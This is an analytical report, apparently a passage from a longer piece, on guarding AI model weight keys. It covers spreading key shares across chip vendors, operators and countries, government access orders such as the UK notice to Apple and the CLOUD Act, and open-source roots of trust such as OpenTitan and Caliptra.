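The weights are just numbers, so they are easy to move to another vendor's chip, but the software that runs them is harder. Engineers have to replace or retune the small programs that do the arithmetic. They must also repeat the model's quality and safety tests, because different chips round numbers differently. The new software image then needs its own audit, measurement and entry in the key-release policy.

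Common tools now do much of this work. According to DataCentreNews UK, PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang, which many companies use to build and serve models, run on the MI455X. AMD's development tools also support coding agents, which should make the remaining work easier.

Confidential mode adds work that ordinary porting doesn't cover. For NVIDIA's chips, developers changed SGLang so that reading back each token no longer delayed the next step, and they changed how another library times programs so that it suits confidential mode. Someone would have to find and fix the equivalent problems on AMD's GPUs. AMD's white paper gives no speeds for those GPUs in confidential mode.

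The largest AI companies already pay most of these costs to get enough chips. Anthropic, for example, runs its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, and DataCentreNews UK reports that Anthropic is deploying up to two gigawatts of AMD's MI455X systems. For such a company, a second confidential platform mainly adds the cost of security engineering. A smaller company would have to pay for the whole port, and probably even more for the hardware. If the second platform has to take over all the traffic in an emergency, the company needs twice as many GPUs.

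An operator could use both platforms every day and run at half capacity when one fails, but then both would hold the weights all the time. It would be safer to run less valuable models on the second platform and leave it out of the main model's key-release policy. An attacker who broke the second platform would then find none of the main model's weights there. In an emergency, a quorum of key servers could change the policy to admit the second platform and remove the first.

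### Diversity with one GPU vendor

A company that can get only NVIDIA GPUs can still use hosts with CPUs from different vendors. If its model fits on one H100, it can rent that GPU with Intel TDX from Google and with AMD SEV-SNP from Microsoft. In its release notes, Google reported vulnerabilities in TDX firmware in February and August 2026, and one in SEV-SNP in April. A company with both hosts ready could have moved its model off the affected one each time.

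Using different generations of NVIDIA GPU gives weaker protection than using different vendors. A firmware flaw in Hopper might not affect Blackwell, but NVIDIA certifies both, so a theft of its signing keys could affect both. If the flaw affected every generation, the company operating the service would have to shut it down or keep running it while vulnerable.

This shortage doesn't affect the key servers, because they don't need GPUs. The company can still divide the decryption key among Intel, AMD and AWS enclaves, even if every machine that finally uses the key has an NVIDIA chip. It can also keep its most valuable model off accelerators that lack confidential computing. elsiejang1 observes that this gets harder as a company adds more kinds of chip, which shortages of computing power push companies to do.

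## Spreading shares across operators and countries

Even if a secret's shares sit on unrelated chips, one government may be able to order the release of enough shares to reconstruct it. In Signal's SVR3, for example, Microsoft ran Intel enclaves, Google ran AMD enclaves, and Amazon ran enclaves of its own design. All five companies are American, and so is Signal. A hacker would have needed exploits for three products, but the US government could have sent orders to everyone involved without asking another country for help.

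Connell and colleagues considered dividing the shares among separate organisations, but thought finding trustworthy ones would be "difficult and expensive". Enclaves let Signal run all three parts itself.

### Juicebox and X's encrypted chat

Juicebox is an open-source protocol that, like SVR3, protects a key with a short PIN and divides it among several servers, called realms. Its designers wanted different organisations to be able to run the realms, so that an order to any one of them would produce only one share. But the protocol works just as well if one company runs them all.

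The social network X did this with the encrypted chat it introduced in 2025. In *A bit more on Twitter/X's new encrypted messaging* (June 2025), Matthew Green agreed with the security developer Matthew Garrett that key storage was the system's major vulnerability. If X ran three ordinary servers, it could combine their shares and try every PIN. In October, X's owner, Elon Musk, nevertheless said he could not read users' messages "even if someone put a gun to my head". Garrett replied, in a post that PlanetGnome republished, that Musk was uninformed about the product, lying or both.

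According to X's *Cryptography primer* as of August 2026, two of the three realms run in hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that do not release shares, even to X's administrators. Recovery takes two shares, so at least one must come from a module. Each realm deletes its share after 20 wrong guesses.

X could ignore the guess limit on its ordinary server, but if the two modules work as X describes, each guess would still need a response from one of them. Together they allow 40 guesses, which gives X a 0.4% chance of finding a random four-digit PIN.

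The primer also states that X operates all three realms, so the modules are a substitute for independent operators rather than an additional safeguard. X's servers also specify which realms each user's app should use. Unless the app has another way to check those realms, a government could order X to direct a new user's shares to three ordinary servers.

### The British order to Apple

Apple normally keeps the keys to customers' iCloud backups in security modules in its own data centres, and can open a backup when a court requires it. Customers can choose a stricter setting, Advanced Data Protection, which Apple says deletes the keys from those modules and leaves them with the customer's devices.

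In January 2025, the British government secretly gave Apple a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain the ability to help with investigations. The notice is still secret, but according to Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers*, the media reported that it applied worldwide. In February, Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain. This affected ten kinds of data, including backups, photos and notes. iMessage kept its end-to-end encryption, though a backup can contain copies of messages.

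Apple could not turn the setting off for people who already had it on, so it said they would have to turn it off themselves to keep their accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026 new British users still could not turn it on, and Apple had set no deadline for existing users to turn it off.

Britain dropped the first notice after months of negotiations with the Trump administration, but the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that it had issued a second, for British users only. Apple challenged the second notice in July 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Apple files complaint against UK govt use of secret orders*. On 19 November, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears national security cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice, but it has yet to decide whether the notice is lawful. Stanciuc (2026),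 in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*, reports that the parties expect a full hearing in the first half of 2027. Apple's arguments will address whether the power covers interception outside Britain and whether the government can use it to regulate the security a company offers.

The details are secret, but Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, writes that Apple appears to have complied by withdrawing the setting. If so, the government changed where Apple keeps new users' keys without obtaining any keys from existing users. It could similarly order the publisher of a split-key app to stop splitting keys for British users, rather than order several holders to release shares. Adding holders in other countries would not protect those users against such an order.

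### What American and British law can compel

The *CLOUD Act* (US Congress, 2018) requires companies that provide communications or remote computing services and are subject to US jurisdiction to disclose customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. The US Department of Justice maintains that the act only restored earlier practice, and that the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, requires every member to have the same power over providers in its territory.

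On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened. A share stored on a server in Paris can therefore still be subject to American law if an American company runs the server.

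An enclave still makes such an order harder to carry out, because if the enclave is intact, the provider has only encrypted memory to hand over. The Justice Department calls the Act "encryption neutral", according to JD Supra, because it creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. But the Act does not stop providers from decrypting data voluntarily, and the government might try to rely on other laws, as it did with Apple in 2016.

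Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* lets a minister issue a notice requiring a telecommunications operator to remove "electronic protection" that the operator or someone acting for it has applied. The minister must first consult the operator and consider the cost, the technical feasibility and the number of users.

| | US orders to providers | British technical capability notices |
|---|---|---|
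| Stored data | the provider must disclose what it controls, in any country | the notice secures the ability to help; a separate warrant or authorisation demands the data |
| Changes to the service | no new power to compel decryption | yes, including the removal of encryption |
| Approval | for message contents, usually a judge's warrant | a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval |
| Secrecy | if a court orders it | automatic, unless the minister permits disclosure |
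| Companies abroad | only those subject to US jurisdiction | can receive notices, but the courts can enforce only some of them |
| Duration | a demand for particular data | two years, unless the minister renews or extends the notice |

A secret government order makes share refresh less effective, because the company under the order can't warn the other holders that its share has leaked. Refreshing on a fixed schedule still helps if the government took the share only once, but under a standing order the government would also receive each new share.

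### A 3-of-5 scheme across five countries

Suppose a company splits the key to its AI model into five shares, any three of which recover it, and places one share in each of five countries:

| Share | Operator | Country | Operator's owner | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Azure | France | Microsoft | Intel TDX |
| 2 | AWS | Germany | Amazon | AWS Nitro |
| 3 | a British hosting company | Britain | an American group | AMD SEV-SNP |
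| 4 | a Swiss hosting company | Switzerland | the same American group | Intel TDX |
| 5 | a Japanese hosting company | Japan | independent | AMD SEV-SNP |

One way to measure independence is to count the fewest parties that together control three shares. The count is three for locations and for operators. For owners it is two, because the American group controls two shares and would need only one other owner's share. For governments it may be one, because American companies own the operators of four shares. Microsoft and Amazon hold two of those four, so the US government would need only one more, from either the group's British subsidiary or its Swiss one. It would have to convince a US court that the group controls that subsidiary's data.

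The chips and the software reduce the count too. All three chip vendors are American, and any two of them cover at least three of the five shares. If a vendor were ordered to sign malicious firmware, an operator would usually still have to install it. If one publisher supplies the key-server program and can update it everywhere, an order to that publisher could expose all five shares. The operators can reduce this risk by building the program themselves from published source code and accepting only updates that someone independent has reviewed.

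The company could replace the American group's subsidiaries with independent British and Swiss hosts, so that the US government could directly order the release of only two shares and would need another country's help to get a third. Traditionally, one government asks another for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty, and the second government's courts or officials review the request. The Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains that the Act allows faster agreements, under which a foreign government can go directly to American companies in cases of serious crime. In return, partner countries must remove their corresponding legal barriers to US requests.

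Britain has had such an agreement with the United States since 2022. NYU's *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act* reports the Justice Department's view that an agreement doesn't by itself give either government jurisdiction over the other's companies. But if the British host does business in America, US courts may have jurisdiction anyway, and the agreement removes a legal reason to refuse a US order.

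The benefit of using several countries therefore depends on how readily their governments cooperate. Suppose each foreign government decides independently whether to hand over its one share. The US government's chance of getting three shares is:

| Shares it can order directly | Others each agree 30% of the time | Others each agree 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66% | 99% |
| 1 | 35% | 97% |
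| 0 | 16% | 94% |

Moving shares from American holders to holders in other countries makes little difference if the governments are close allies, but a large difference if they often refuse one another's requests. These figures leave out the simplest way to get the key, which is to order the model's owner to recover it. If the owner can collect three shares whenever it likes, its own government may be able to make it do so, wherever the holders are.

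### Does one enclave already divide trust?

Recruiting five operators may seem unnecessary if a single enclave already involves two parties, the chip's maker and the machine's operator. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) make this argument for Google's system for analysing data from people's phones, saying that the data stays private as long as either the hardware maker's guarantees hold or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. A flaw in the chip is not enough to expose the data, because someone with access must also exploit it.

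If the chip's maker and the machine's operator each have an independent 10% chance of failing, an attacker who needs both to fail would succeed only 1% of the time. This reasoning works well for a dishonest operator who has no exploit, or a foreign government that can pressure the chip's maker but can't reach the machine. It doesn't apply to Nitro, because Amazon is both maker and operator.

The argument fails when an operator can use an interposer to defeat the maker's protection without the maker's help. The attacker's chance then rises from 1% to 10%, the figure for the operator alone. Similarly, if a British company runs American chips, the British government may need only that company's cooperation.

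Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks because they required "a very high degree of sophistication" and had no known mitigation. That exclusion was easier to defend in 2024, before TEE.fail and DDRop showed how cheap such attacks can be. Eichner and colleagues also called combining enclaves with secure multi-party computation an important future direction. Adding a second operator that uses a different vendor's enclave restores some of the division of trust.

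### Delay, loss of access and conflicting laws

A message takes about a fifth of a second to travel from Europe to Japan and back. The owner can ask all five holders at once and continue when the third replies, so the distance adds little delay when a machine fetches a key once at start-up. But in secret-shared inference with 32 layers and 100 rounds per layer, as in the earlier example, the messages alone would take 640 seconds per token.

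Distance can also make outages and political disputes harder to deal with. An AWS outage in October 2025 left some people unable to use Signal for a while, even though Amazon had no access to their messages. A 3-of-5 scheme survives the loss of any two holders. If sanctions forced American companies to stop serving the owner in the original example, the owner would lose four shares and could no longer recover the key. Limiting each country to two shares prevents any one government from taking the key or cutting off access to it.

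An operator holding a share may face conflicting legal demands. A US court could demand a share from Microsoft's data centre in Paris, while a French law from 1968 restricts companies from giving commercial or technical information to foreign authorities outside treaty channels. The CLOUD Act lets a provider ask a court, normally within 14 days, to cancel or change a demand that conflicts with foreign law. But this applies only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States and the customer is neither American nor living there. In other cases, providers must rely on older legal principles about respect for foreign law, and the outcome is less certain. An operator that faces penalties in both countries may decline to hold a share, which is one reason independent organisations are expensive to recruit.

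### Governments' case for lawful access

Governments object that such schemes can put evidence beyond the reach of any court. Martin quotes a British spokesperson who pointed out that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, parcel or car, and argued that "the online world is no different". On this view, elected governments and judges should decide who gets access, and technology companies should not be able to overrule them by how they design their systems. The spokesperson also said that the government never has direct access to a company's systems or data.

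Privacy International argues that a weakness created for one government can also help hackers and that it encourages other states to demand the same access. Some of the secrecy around government demands for access may be unnecessary. In 2018, technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that details of any access scheme would probably become public and that criminals would not all switch to other services as a result.

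The government's argument is stronger for personal messages than for an AI model's weights. A suspect may refuse to unlock a backup, and a split key can leave investigators with nobody else to ask. A model usually belongs to a known company, and a court can order that company to hand over the weights or let inspectors test the model, so investigators have less need to approach the holders of the key shares in secret.

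A threshold scheme could also build in lawful access, with each holder releasing its share only after a court in its own country approves. Three courts would have to agree before anyone could recover the key, so no government could abuse the arrangement alone. But a murder investigation in one country could fail because judges in three others refused. The holders would also need a procedure for releasing shares without the owner's consent, and a hacker could try to exploit it with forged court orders.

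## Open-source and RISC-V roots of trust

A committee that must survive the loss of any one enclave type needs at least four independent types, and Intel, AMD and Amazon supply only three. Open-source hardware might provide a fourth. Its designers publish the circuit descriptions and firmware, so anyone can look for flaws, and a company other than the usual vendors can make the chip.

Open designs are either root-of-trust chips or enclaves. A root-of-trust chip checks a machine's firmware at start-up, stores a few keys and signs statements. It can hold a 32-byte share but cannot run an AI model. An enclave can run a whole workload. The open enclaves use RISC-V, an instruction set that any chip maker can adopt without a licence fee.

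### OpenTitan

OpenTitan is a small, separate security chip that Google and its partners spent seven years designing. The British non-profit lowRISC maintains the design, and Nuvoton, a Taiwanese company, makes the first version. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Chromebooks containing it were on sale by March 2026, and Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year.

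OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* describes how the chip starts:

1. Code in permanent memory checks the signature on a second program, the ROM extension. Only the "Silicon Creator", the company whose public keys went into the chip at the factory, can sign this program.
2. The ROM extension checks the next program against the keys of the "Silicon Owner", whoever owns the chip at the time. It also derives fresh keys from a secret unique to the chip and from measurements of the software.
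3. The owner's software takes over.

A new owner can replace the previous owner's keys but not the Silicon Creator's. The Silicon Creator also certifies the chip's identity key, which certifies a key for the owner. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation* explains that the owner can also certify this second key with its own certificate authority. If the owner's other machines then accept only the owner's certificates, the Silicon Creator could not later certify a simulated chip and pass it off as one of the owner's. The owner still has to rely on the Silicon Creator's certificate when the chip arrives.

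The ROM extension is a greater risk, because the Silicon Creator can sign new versions of it. The keys that protect stored secrets depend on a value that the signer puts in the extension's header, not on a hash of the extension. If someone installed a malicious version with the same value, it could probably unlock a share already on the chip. The chip's attestation would reveal the new version, but perhaps only after the share had leaked.

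OpenTitan also does not encrypt the main processor's memory. A server with an OpenTitan chip is as exposed to TEE.fail or DDRop as one without it.

### Caliptra

Caliptra is a block of circuitry that chip makers build into larger chips, such as processors or GPUs. It takes up about a quarter of a square millimetre. Microsoft founded the project with AMD, Google and NVIDIA in 2022.

According to CHIPS Alliance (2024), the open-hardware group that hosts the project, Caliptra's permanent code checks and measures Caliptra's firmware at start-up. Each program that the rest of the chip loads then gives Caliptra a measurement of the next program before starting it. Caliptra signs these measurements with a key that never leaves the block.

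The chip's vendor and its owner, usually a cloud provider, both sign Caliptra's firmware. If the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's key, Caliptra won't start firmware without the owner's signature. A government would then need both companies' signatures to install a backdoor in the firmware.

The vendor's certificate authority certifies each chip's identity at the factory. On delivery, the owner can burn random data into the fuses, which changes the keys the chip uses from then on. Someone who copied the chip's secret in the factory could then no longer impersonate the chip. CHIPS Alliance (2026) also expects Caliptra to adopt a specification that lets cloud operators and their tenants install their own identity certificates.

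AMD has committed to using Caliptra in server processors, and Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in chips they design for their clouds. Dark Reading's *Chip Giants Finalize Spec to Bake Security Into Silicon* (2024) reported that the first chips would appear in 2026. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* lists Caliptra among the projects Google uses in its own hardware.

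Caliptra would prevent the part of TEE.fail that exposed Intel's certification key. The key was exposed because an enclave used it in main memory, whereas Caliptra works in its own memory on the chip. But a customer's data still has to cross the memory bus, and Caliptra does not encrypt that data. The specification also does not cover attacks that open the chip's package, and it leaves physical countermeasures to each chip maker.

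How much Caliptra controls depends on how the chip maker integrates it. In the original arrangement, another component loads Caliptra's firmware. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler et al., 2023) points out that Caliptra can't reliably measure a component that ran before its own firmware, so that component is the real root of trust. Version 2.0 added a mode in which Caliptra starts the chain of trust itself, but chip makers can still choose the original arrangement.

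Caliptra may make an AMD processor a safer holder of a share, but it does not add a new holder. The share still counts as AMD's, because AMD makes the chip, signs its firmware and certifies its identity.

### Keystone and CoVE

Keystone, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2020, is a kit for building enclaves on RISC-V processors. At start-up, the machine's root of trust measures a small program called the security monitor and certifies its key. The monitor then uses a standard RISC-V feature to control which memory addresses each program can reach, and signs attestation reports for the enclaves.

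Keystone is still mainly a research platform, and no company signs its firmware or certifies its chips, so whoever builds the machine has to do both. The public code comes with a test key that anyone can read, so attestation reports from a machine that still uses it prove nothing. The basic version also leaves enclave data unencrypted in main memory, so someone watching the memory bus can read it directly, without building a dictionary of ciphertexts.

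The Confidential VM Extension (CoVE) is the RISC-V counterpart of Intel TDX. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to each virtual machine, but a separate security manager stops it from reading their contents. The root of trust measures this manager at start-up, and a chain of certificates covers the manager and each virtual machine. The chip or platform maker signs the manager, and the chip maker certifies the hardware. CoVE leaves the method of memory encryption to the chip maker. Two CoVE processors could therefore differ greatly in how well they resist an interposer, or both could have the same weakness as Intel's and AMD's processors.

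Google's list of confidential machines includes none with CoVE. Rivos, a RISC-V company whose engineers helped write CoVE, may be the closest to offering a server product. According to OpenTitan's timeline, Rivos completed a chip design with a built-in version of OpenTitan in October 2025. A quorum cannot yet use Keystone or CoVE to add another enclave vendor.

### Does the chip match the design?

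Open source lets a buyer check the design, but not whether the chip they receive matches it. A factory or someone with access to its files could add a few transistors that leak a key, and the chip would still start normally and carry a valid certificate.

Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes the most thorough testing of a finished open chip. The German laboratory etched and milled the packages open, fired lasers at the circuits to cause errors, and tried to extract keys from side channels such as power use. The work led to several improvements, but Fraunhofer has not described the individual flaws. It has also joined the OpenTitan coalition, so it is not fully independent. The tests measured how well the chip resists attack and would not necessarily reveal a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a secret signal.

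To find such a circuit, someone has to compare the chip with its layout. In 2023, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy ground down four chips, photographed them with an electron microscope and compared the images with layout files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. They found 37 of the changes and missed three, all in the chip with the smallest features, which was made on a 28-nanometre process. AMD's current server processors have much smaller features than that chip.

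This method destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. Suppose a buyer inspects 50 of 1,000 chips, and inspection never misses a hidden circuit. If a tenth of the chips contain one, the buyer has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one. If only one chip does, the chance is 5%. Inspection therefore works well against a factory that alters every chip, but poorly against an attacker who replaces one on its way to a particular customer.

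The buyer also needs the layout. Caliptra's public files cover only the logical design, and chip factories usually keep the details of their transistors and wiring confidential. NIST (2026) summarises a talk by an IBM researcher about using manufacturing data to detect tampering without destroying the chip, but the buyer would have to trust the factory's data. Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness* says that manufacturers must pass an audit before they can claim to use Caliptra. The audit gives buyers some assurance that a product follows the public design, but not that a particular chip is unaltered.

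Openness therefore makes accidental flaws easier to find and does much less against deliberate tampering.

### One design in many chips

Caliptra's developers intend chip makers to use its code without modification. If AMD, NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft all do so, one bug could affect chips from all four, including the cloud providers' own security chips. Suppose a key server requires evidence from both AMD's processor and Google's hardware, so that one forged report isn't enough to get a key. It would lose some of that protection if both relied on the same faulty code.

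OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes one such bug in Caliptra's permanent code. During a firmware update, an attacker could have Caliptra check a genuine program, then swap in a different one before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation would still report the genuine program's hash. The flawed code can't be replaced in chips already made.

But to use it, an attacker must already control the firmware of another controller on the chip. Chip makers supply much of that firmware themselves, so the attacker might need a different flaw for each vendor. Other bugs disclosed in 2026 were narrower. One let permission to debug one device work on others with the same unlocking key (OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*), and another left some encrypted data unprotected against tampering (OSV's *CVE-2026-6458*).

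Supporters of shared code can reply that more people review it. In 2023, before Caliptra's first release, two consultants from the security firm NCC Group spent 30 working days on the code and found 26 vulnerabilities, which the developers fixed within weeks. lowRISC, Google and Microsoft have done further testing on version 2.2. By contrast, the ETH Zurich team could not study Intel's checks as they had studied AMD's, because of Intel's secrecy. EntrySign supports the case for shared code even better, because an outside reader of AMD's code might well have recognised the key copied from a public standard.

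Review has limits too. The most serious flaw NCC found in its audit also let an attacker have one program checked and another loaded. The developers fixed it, but three years later a similar flaw turned up in a newer version. Kisliakov and colleagues also found hundreds of places where the code, which is written in Rust, switches off the language's safety checks, and they had no time to examine them all.

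Whether shared code is an improvement depends on how many vendors an attacker has to break. Suppose each of three vendors' own designs has a 5% chance of a break, independent of the others. They then adopt a common design that is five times safer, but a break in it exposes all three:

| Shares the attacker needs | Three separate designs | One shared design |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor holds the whole secret | 5% | 1% |
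| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 1% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 1% |

The shared design leaves a customer who relies on one vendor much better off, but a customer with a 3-of-3 scheme 80 times worse off. The example exaggerates the danger, since Caliptra is only one part of each chip and attackers need a second flaw to exploit some of its bugs. But it shows why the same decision can be sensible for AMD's ordinary customers and bad for an owner who splits a key between AMD and NVIDIA.

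Pairing Caliptra with OpenTitan doesn't completely remove the problem either, because Caliptra reuses parts of OpenTitan's design, and Google and lowRISC work on both. A quorum of Intel, AMD and Amazon enclaves is less exposed for now, because neither Intel nor Amazon is among Caliptra's founders.

### OpenTitan as a fourth holder

Of the four designs, only OpenTitan could add a separate holder today. Google says that customers can buy the chip from a commercial partner or have it made themselves. A company could use one as follows:

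1. It checks the Silicon Creator's certificate, installs its own keys and certifies the chip's owner identity.
2. It loads a small program that it has written or audited, and sends the chip a share encrypted to a key generated inside it.
3. When a machine asks for the share, the program checks its attestation and releases the share as the other key servers do.

Someone would have to write that program, and it would have to check Intel's and AMD's certificate chains on a chip that currently has only 128 kilobytes of main working memory. The program could leave the checking to an ordinary server and verify only that server's signature, but anyone who broke into the server could then obtain the share.

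The chip would be a useful addition because its weaknesses differ from those of the other holders. Its working memory is on the chip, so an attacker has no memory module to attach an interposer to, and its designers tried to resist the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. It would also add a manufacturer outside the United States, Nuvoton. The company splitting the secret should still find out who holds the Silicon Creator's keys, because Google took part in the chip's design and deployment.

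With a fourth holder, the owner could move from a 2-of-3 scheme to 3-of-4. If each holder again has an independent 10% chance of a break and a 10% chance of losing its share, the risk of theft falls from 2.8% to 0.4%, while the risk of losing the key rises from 2.8% to 5.2%. A commercial hardware security module, like those that X uses for its encrypted chat, could also be the fourth holder. It would need less programming because it is a finished product, but the owner usually could not read its design or replace its firmware.
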